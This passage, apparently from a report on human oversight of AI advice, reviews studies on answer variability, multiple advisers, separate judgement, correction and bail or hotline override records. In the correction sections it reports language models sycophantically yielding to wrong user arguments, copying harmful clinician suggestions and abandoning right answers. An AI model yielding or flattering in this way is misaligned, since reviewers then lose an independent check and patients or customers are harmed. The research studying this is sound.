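Language models can give different answers to the same question, but most chat programs show only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, try three displays. These showed one answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, or ten answers with matching phrases in the same colour. The displays had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed, but a study this small could easily have missed one.

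In interviews, many participants treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another, who saw the answers conflict, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a third took varied answers as evidence that the model knew a lot, and a fourth found them more human.

One question was a riddle about who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, because she has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family. A participant who went with the majority would have been wrong, but the disagreement showed that the question needed more thought.

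*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied conflicting answers on a larger scale, with 348 participants in Japan. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They made a first judgement, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then decided. Each system was right on 70% of the cases, but the systems made different mistakes.

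Participants with three advisers made better decisions than those with one about income (73.7% correct compared with 70.6%) and dating, but not significantly better decisions about reoffending. Five advisers gave no further benefit. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when most of the advisers disagreed with their first judgement.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous panel | Split panel | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous panel | Split panel |
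|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, participants were about two to three times as likely to keep a right answer against a wrong majority, but much less likely to accept the majority's answer when it was right. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the disagreements at random. The advisers probably agreed more on easy cases, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference.

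When five advisers split four to one, participants' final decisions were more accurate than their first judgements on all three tasks, but when the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve on any task and participants became less confident on two. A reviewer faced with a three-to-two split knows that the case is difficult but has no help in deciding it, so she would do better to look for evidence or pass the case on than to reread all five explanations.

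Conflicting answers can also let people choose the one they already believed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from AI systems. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. When one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the figure rose to 64.5%.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people received a second opinion on an AI recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, participants followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected correct ones more often, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI system. When participants could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. A complaints desk might therefore provide a button for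 requesting a second opinion instead of showing one on every case.

The display often changes how much people follow advice without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice, some of which split it up by the kind of data behind it. Across the four, each one-point rise in the percentage of right advice that participants followed came with a 0.88-point fall in the percentage of wrong advice they overrode. This was close to what would happen if they had agreed more often with all advice, right or wrong. Overall accuracy still rose with agreement, because the advice was right more often than wrong.

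### Judging separately

A bank could withhold any advice from the reviewer until she has decided. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues calculated how this procedure would have performed on 10 existing datasets, which cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. Judging separately was more accurate on all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

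The gain came from how the two procedures resolve disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| Cases in which the first person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Right decision when one person receives advice | Right decision when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice tended to stick to their first judgement, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. In 100 cases, having a second person break ties adds about eight correct decisions where the AI was right and loses about four where it was wrong.

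Separate judgement was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, separate judgement was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people advice and 17.2 points less accurate than letting them work without AI. A reviewer whose main job is to catch the system's errors therefore has reason to be wary of the overall result.

A simple model shows when advice would do better. Let h be the chance that a person judging alone is right, and a the chance that the AI is right. Suppose their errors are independent and a second person would be equally accurate. The accuracy of judging separately is

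ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the AI. For someone who receives advice, let r be the share of wrong advice she rejects when it contradicts her, and t the share of right advice she accepts when it contradicts her. Her accuracy is

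ha + h(1 − a)r + (1 − h)at.

The formulas are the same except that r and t replace the second person's accuracy, h. Showing advice is better only if the reviewer judges conflicting advice more reliably than a colleague would judge the case from scratch. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.9, judging separately gives the right answer 92.8% of the time. If the reviewer sees the advice and, when it conflicts with her answer, rejects 80% of wrong advice but accepts only 34% of right advice, as in the table, she is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

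In practice, people often struggle with the same cases as the AI, so their errors are not independent of the AI's. Across all the disagreements in the table, the second person was right only about 62% of the time, whereas the earlier example of passing a complaint to a senior colleague assumed 95%. At 62%, with the same cost of 20, consulting the colleague would not be worthwhile even if the claim were equally likely to be valid or invalid.

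The procedure's accuracy therefore depends on which second person breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted these people into three groups by accuracy. The procedure was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than advice when the tie-breaker came from the best group, depending on the first person's skill, but 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker came from the worst group.

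Even when the advice included explanations, separate judgement was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right 51% of the time, too close to guessing for a second person's judgement to settle much.

The procedure also takes more work, because 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. A desk that handles 200 complaints a day, with disagreements on a third of them, would need about 67 second reviews a day, and the first reviewer would not save time as they would with a system like the Default Assistant. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with one advised person, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human judgement. A bank with a fixed number of staff would need to know how the procedure compares with two advised reviewers.

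Nobody ran the procedure live in this study. The people who broke the ties did not know they were doing so, whereas a senior colleague who receives only disputed complaints would know that they were disputed. She might take more care, or she might get into the habit of siding with her junior.

### When uniform answers hide errors

A bank has good reason to want uniform answers from its system, because customers with the same facts should get the same decision and players in the assembly-line game learned regular failures more easily than irregular ones. But a system can become more uniform without becoming more accurate. If its recommendations vary because it has no call logs, giving it the logs may fix both the variation and the errors. If the bank instead runs the system five times and shows the reviewer only the most common answer, many of the errors will remain, but she will no longer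 see that the answers disagreed.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system is wrong on 20 of 200 complaints a day, and the reviewer has time to examine 40. The five runs disagree on 40 complaints, including 12 of the 20 errors. If she can see where the runs disagree, she examines those 40 complaints and catches 12 errors. If she sees only the most common answer, which is wrong on the same 20 complaints, and picks 40 at random, she catches four errors on average. Showing only the most common answer therefore makes the recommendations look more consistent but lets an average of eight more wrong decisions a day reach customers.

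Training a model to write coherent explanations without improving its answers might lead people to accept more of its mistakes, as they did when Theta's explanations were consistent. None of these experiments tested this by removing the contradictions from the same wrong answers.

Showing disagreement has a drawback too, because people may trust unanimous answers too much. In the example, the five runs agree on eight of the errors, so a reviewer who checks only the split cases will miss them. Reviewers would still need to check some cases at random.

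The bank can have both uniform decisions and a visible warning. It could use a fixed rule to choose one recommendation, so that identical complaints get identical treatment, and separately flag any complaint on which the runs disagreed. The flag would also spare the reviewer from reading five explanations. Before relying on the flag, the bank should run the system several times on settled complaints and check that it is wrong more often when its answers differ. Audits can measure how often the answers differ when the same complaint is repeated or reworded.

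## Experiments on how systems respond to correction

Suppose the complaints system recommends refusing a refund because the customer paid a day late. The reviewer knows that the customer's branch closed early that day, so she overrides the recommendation and refunds the $100. Her correction changes this decision. If she is discussing the case with the system in a chat, it may also change the advice she gets for the rest of the session. If the bank stores her decision and shows it to the system alongside similar complaints, it may affect other customers.

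A bank might want one of these effects without the others. For example, it could pay the refund at once but keep the decision out of the system's records until somebody has checked it.

### Adjusting a forecast

People are more willing to use a system if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this as a remedy for algorithm aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger.

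In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and accurate predictions earned them more money. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when its predictions could not be changed and 76% when participants could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

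A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control was needed.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Even 2 percentiles of control raised use by about 20 points, and the differences between the three adjustable versions could be due to chance.

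The adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In a third experiment, participants tried one method, saw how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more predictions. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). Those who could adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people seem to have benefited mainly because having a little control made them willing to use a model they would otherwise have rejected.

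Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated the effect with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The share choosing the model rose from 51.1% to 73.9% when participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and time of day, but these made no significant difference to how many chose it (63.9% compared with 60.2%).

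Giving people control over a model's recommendations can also make results worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the student task and a choice between equally accurate recommendations from a model and from another person. Letting participants adjust the recommendations raised the share choosing the model by 7 percentage points, from 66%, but also increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants were slightly less likely to change the least accurate quarter of recommendations (60%) than the rest (64%), and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones.

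These participants had no information that the model lacked, and they never found out whether their changes had helped. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people know something the algorithm doesn't. A complaints reviewer who has heard a phone call may have that kind of knowledge. A $10 cap on adjustments would stop a bank's reviewers from making wild changes, but also from correcting a wrongly refused $100 refund. Because people are more likely to use a model when they have even slight control over it, allowing small adjustments could also increase reliance on an unreliable system.

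### How a reviewer's opinion changes the advice

Nothing participants did in the forecasting experiments affected the model's next prediction, but a reviewer's comments can change a language model's advice because they become part of its input.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in medicine. Eric Horvitz, who designed LookOut, is one of the senior authors. The team took 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight language models in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions:

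- It saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list, which included the correct diagnosis.
- It also saw a flawed list, which left out the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient.

The models had instructions to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the expert's list made all 21 versions more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The flawed list lowered that likelihood by 5.4 points on average, with a significant drop in 14 versions. GPT-4o's likelihood fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

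The expert's list contained the answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the models improved with good input by reasoning better or by copying. The models did copy some bad suggestions, including harmful steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

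A reviewer may not notice this copying, because the model presents her suggestions as part of its own analysis. Suppose she types "I think he paid late" and then asks for a recommendation. If the system recommends refusal and gives three reasons, its answer looks like a second opinion but may largely restate her own.

Lopez and colleagues therefore suggest asking for the model's analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks, at least with models that conform easily. They also tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, the statement recovered the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input and kept the benefit of expert input. A complaints desk could do both by saving the system's recommendation before the reviewer types anything and giving her a box to tick when she is unsure.

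### When a system yields too easily

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician argues with a model. After each model chose one diagnosis, a scripted clinician argued for the right one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

The last column below is an added calculation for cases where the clinician and the model disagree. It assumes that one of them is right, and that it is the clinician 70% of the time. If the model yields to a share c of the clinician's right arguments and a share w of the wrong ones, the clinician is right in 0.7c / (0.7c + 0.3w) of the cases where the model yields.

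| Model | Yielded to a right argument | Yielded to a wrong argument | Chance the clinician is right if the model yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 71% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 90% |

GPT-4o yielded almost every time, so its agreement raises the clinician's chance of being right only from 70% to 71%, though she may well feel more confident. A system that always yields gives the reviewer no independent check, however good its first answer was.

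Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning is much stronger evidence that the clinician is right, but that model also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. If it doesn't change its answer, her chance of being right falls only to about 65%, so she shouldn't give up for that reason alone. To interpret either response, she needs a mental model of how the system reacts to arguments as well as where it makes mistakes.

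Reviewers often challenge a system without giving a reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended on how much the model could write before answering again. When Qwen3-4B could write about 70 words, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, with no clear effect on accuracy. When it could write about 750 words, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

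Lee gives a rule for when such challenges help. Let a be the system's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, this limit is 76%. If a complaints system that is right 90% of the time reacted in the same way, challenging every recommendation would correct about 4 mistakes per 100 complaints and introduce about 12. The reviewer should therefore save the question for recommendations she already has reason to doubt. Larger models will have different rates, but the rule still applies.

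Making a model less likely to abandon right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from abandoning right answers. In a test without written reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found worse results from bare challenges, which made models abandon right answers but did not repair wrong ones. One possible explanation is that a model can rework a multiple-choice problem but cannot recall a fact it never learned. A reviewer who thinks the payment date is wrong would do better to supply the bank statement than to ask whether the system is sure.

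How a reviewer words her disagreement also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 leading models in about 760,000 short exchanges. They compared each model's second answer, given after the user objected, with the answer it gave when they deleted the objection. The table shows how far two kinds of objection shifted the answers of four of the models on 240 moral questions.

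| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite answer | User mildly disputes the answer without giving another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

How easily a stated opinion swayed a model barely predicted how easily a bare dispute would sway it. After an update, a reviewer's "are you sure?" might sway the model much more than before.

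Both kinds of objection had far more effect on close calls. A stated opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions they had answered inconsistently than on questions they had always answered the same way. Reviewers presumably dispute close calls more than easy cases, so an average over all cases will understate how often the system yields to them.

The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so these figures measure how much the models changed their answers, not whether they made mistakes. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A bank that counted only how often each model changed its answer would treat these two behaviours as the same.

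### When a decision becomes a precedent

A correction can outlast the session if the bank stores it. Many systems search past decisions for similar cases and show them to the language model along with the written policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of a past case's facts from the influence of its recorded decision.

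The researchers paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds, warranties and insurance claims, and wrote 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. They gave the model each request with three past cases that were nearly identical, except for details that made them clearly deserve approval or refusal. They then changed the recorded decisions in those cases but not the facts.

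| Recorded decisions on the three past cases | Approval rate when their facts called for approval | Approval rate when their facts called for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All refused | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points on average. But when no decisions were shown, past cases whose facts deserved approval lowered the new request's approval rate by 23.8 points. A guest with ten minutes of hot water seemed to have a minor inconvenience compared with guests who had none.

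The team repeated the test on six Claude and GPT models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, while the other three, including the largest from each company, showed no clear tendency to do so. But the facts of past cases shifted all six models' answers, by 13 to 41 points, so past cases can still bias a model when the recorded decisions are hidden.

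Warnings reduced the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek but did not eliminate it. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that cases should be decided by the written criteria reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, while telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced it to 29.1. When a keyword search selected the past cases from a store, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions.

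One mistaken override could spread through the complaints desk. Suppose the system correctly recommends a refund for a customer whose branch closed early, but a reviewer misses the closure notice and refuses it. The bank stores the refusal. When another customer of that branch complains, the search finds the stored case and the system recommends refusal. A second reviewer, who has only three minutes for the case, agrees, and the bank stores that refusal too. By the fourth complaint, all three past cases on the screen may be refusals that stem from the first mistake, although they look like the separate judgements of three reviewers. The desk's similar-case consistency would then be excellent, even though every refusal was wrong.

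Yao and colleagues did not test such a chain. They changed all the recorded decisions at once, and a single wrong one would presumably have less effect. They also chose close calls and wrote the past cases themselves. The recorded decisions had little effect when the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy (6.3 points, which could be due to chance). A mistake would therefore probably spread mainly to very similar complaints, which are the ones for which a bank most wants to use precedents.

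The bank could keep an override out of the store until a second person has checked it against the evidence. It could also record which past cases the system was given for each recommendation. With that record, if a customer wins an appeal against the first refusal, the bank can find and reopen the later refusals that relied on it.

### Complying with an override while disagreeing

A bank must also decide whether the system should carry out an override immediately or state its disagreement first.

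A system has good reasons to comply with an override at once. The reviewer has the authority to decide and may know something the system doesn't. If she is stopping a refund that is due to go to the wrong account at five o'clock, an argument at 4:59 could let it go through. The system might also talk her out of a correct override, since explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Developers' rules may require a model to accept certain corrections.

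In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants' changes made the recommendations worse on average. A reviewer who has misread a date would want the system to tell her before the refusal letter goes out, rather than silently comply.

The value of a system stating its disagreement depends partly on how often reviewers' overrides are right. Records of deployed systems may help to show this. Suppose 70 of every 100 overrides are right and the system's recommendation was correct in the other 30. Objections that lead the reviewer to withdraw 15 of the wrong overrides reduce errors only if she withdraws fewer than 15 of the right ones. A short objection that points to a record, such as a payment dated 3 March, should help her tell right overrides from wrong ones better than a persuasive paragraph would.

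The bank can have the system comply with a reviewer and still show where it disagrees. The system saves its recommendation and evidence before it receives the reviewer's opinion. When she overrides it, her decision takes effect immediately, and the screen shows any record that contradicts her. She doesn't have to answer the objection. If she has stopped a payment, she can release it later. But if her decision would send a payment or a letter, the bank can hold the payment or letter for ten minutes in case she changes her mind.

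The system should still use any new fact the reviewer supplies, such as the early closure of the branch, in its later advice on the case. But her override should not erase the original recommendation, because a senior colleague who checks the decision will need to see both the recommendation and the override. The bank can decide separately whether to store the case as a precedent.

None of these experiments tested this combination. A bank could test it by showing the system's objection after a random half of overrides, then having someone who doesn't know which cases those were check the final decisions.

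## Records of overrides and interruptions in deployed systems

A bank cannot easily tell from its records how often its reviewers' overrides are right, because the records seldom show which refusals were wrong. Economists face a similar problem when they study American judges' decisions about whom to release before trial.

### Measuring bail overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges see recommendations from an algorithm that uses facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6. It recommends detaining anyone who scores a 6, but judges can overrule it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

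By law, these judges may consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. This gives researchers a clear standard, but they can apply it only to the people the judges released, since nobody knows what a detained person would have done. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about everyone detained, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

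They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 85% the algorithm scored as safest. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm does exactly as well as it does. She does worse only if the people she releases get into trouble more often than those the algorithm would have released.

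The researchers still had to estimate how the defendants the algorithm would have released would behave, including those whom judges had detained. The court's rota assigned defendants almost at random among judges on comparable shifts, so those judges saw similar defendants. Within any group of low-scoring defendants, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of the people released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group.

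| Defendants released | Share who missed court or were arrested again |
|---|---|
| The 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing | 13.8% (estimate) |
| Everyone | 14.7% (estimate) |
| The 83% who actually went free | 15.9% |

If a judge detained people at random, the expected misconduct rate among those she released would also be 14.7%. The actual rate was higher, so on the whole the judges were detaining the wrong people. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

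Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised the number of cases. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 cases. Detaining the other 17 therefore prevented only one or two cases, while detaining 17 people at random would have prevented two or three.

The 90% figure changed little when the researchers relied less on extending the line (at least 87%) or weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it does (91%). The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Both figures describe the combined effect of a judge's overrides, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have made some good overrides. Some overrides may not have been deliberate, because the researchers counted defendants as detained if they could not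 pay bail, and the judge may have expected them to pay.

### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict their performance in the second, so luck does not explain the whole difference between them.

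Both groups of judges treated the facts the algorithm used, such as criminal record, in much the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information the algorithm did not use.

Much of that information was in the report judges read before each hearing. The report included the defendant's address, details of the charge and a court officer's notes. The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were more likely to release people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

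The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Across all the judges, the additional detentions were mainly of people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they produced no detectable fall in the misconduct rate.

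Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. Similarly, a good reviewer on a complaints desk might override a refusal because she has heard the customer's phone call. A weaker reviewer might override a refund because a different customer, who was also angry, turned out to be lying the day before.

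A bank would struggle to identify which of its reviewers do better than its algorithm. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers had to sort judges into groups by probability, so some are probably in the wrong group.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what people do when a system malfunctions, whereas the bail algorithm was working as its designers intended. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool flags a case if it scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, and staff then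 need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the score's inputs. Many of the displayed scores were therefore wrong, though usually not by much. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what they had done.

| What staff saw | Share of cases they investigated |
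|---|---|
| Any flagged case | 66% |
| A flagged case that should not have had a flag | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been flagged whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions also tended to be justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the rest.

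They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated wrongly flagged cases only nine percentage points less often than flagged cases in general, and they investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since staff are supposed to consider more than the score.

Staff had paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58% of similar cases before, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

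De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to what staff could see. Staff had taken the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers question whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed a score with no explanation. Displaying the facts behind the score might have helped staff find the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

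Suppose a bank's complaints system loses its connection to the payments database, treats every customer as having paid nothing, and refuses a complaint for that reason. A reviewer who opens the customer's account record will see the payment and override the refusal. If the bank has replaced that record with the system's own summary, she will see the same incorrect zero the system used.

The hotline study is compatible with the bail study. It compares staff decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, so it shows that people can partly make up for a faulty tool, but not that they can outperform a working one. The bail judges might also have noticed a fault of this kind, and the hotline staff might have done worse than the corrected score.

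### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change decisions without telling the reviewer anything new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a bail law in Kentucky, where court officers phone judges with the details of each case. Before the law took effect in June 2011, the officer could mention whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how the algorithm calculated risk. Judges could still require money bail by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

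The recommendations affected decisions even when judges already knew the defendant's risk level. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some of this rise may reflect the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had apparently been doing in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, though their low risk had always been obvious.

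Albright argues that a recommendation to release shifted some of the blame for a visible mistake from judges to the legislators who wrote it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake and may blame the judge, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. The records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

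The same pressure can make people too cautious when the system recommends caution. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss if they overrule a recommendation and are wrong. In the earlier example, paying is worth 100 if the claim is valid and −100 if it isn't, and refusing is worth 0. The bank therefore wants the reviewer to pay whenever the probability p that the claim is valid is above 0.5.

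Now suppose the system recommends refusal, and paying an invalid claim against its advice would cause the reviewer trouble with her manager that she counts as another 100. To her, paying is worth

100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 200,

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. She will therefore refuse a claim that she thinks is 60% likely to be valid, although the bank would want her to pay it. Her phone calls and local knowledge then count for less than they should.

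McLaughlin and Spiess show that the system can reduce this problem by recommending the safe option less often, or by making no recommendation when it is unsure. The reviewer can then use what she knows without going against a recommendation. This result comes from their theoretical model, not from observing real decision-makers.

### Why overrides help in some places and not others

In the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but the advice made no significant difference to their error rates. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, also describes an analysis in which the recommendations alone misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did. This is close to the opposite of the bail result. The two courts used different algorithms, and a judge's overrides are more likely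 to help if the algorithm is poor.

Overrides are also more likely to help if the reviewer has useful information that the system lacks. Hotline staff, for example, had heard a caller describe a child's situation. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm ignored, but most judges used them badly.

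Feedback might have helped judges, who rarely see the results of their own decisions because a different judge usually hears about a released defendant's new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well. They attribute this to participants learning the right answer after each prediction, since people in similar studies without feedback did much worse. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on the people they released who later got into trouble. Such reports would leave out everyone who was wrongly detained.

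Override rates also depend partly on how much effort or risk an override involves for the person making it. A Kentucky judge could override with two words but might then be held responsible for the result. A hotline worker had to persuade a supervisor that a flagged case didn't need investigating, yet staff declined to investigate about a third of flagged cases.

Doctors' overrides are a similar mixture of good and bad. Angelova and colleagues cite research on treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

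In hospital software, the volume of warnings is a further problem. Suppose a prescribing system issues 1,000 warnings a week, of which 50 matter. A doctor who dismisses 95% of them may be acting on exactly the right 50, but if she does so without reading them, she will miss about 47 of the 50. Reading each warning for half a minute would take her more than eight hours a week, so she is likely to skim. The hospital could issue fewer warnings, but it would first have to find out which ones doctors are right to dismiss.

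### Approving and interrupting software agents

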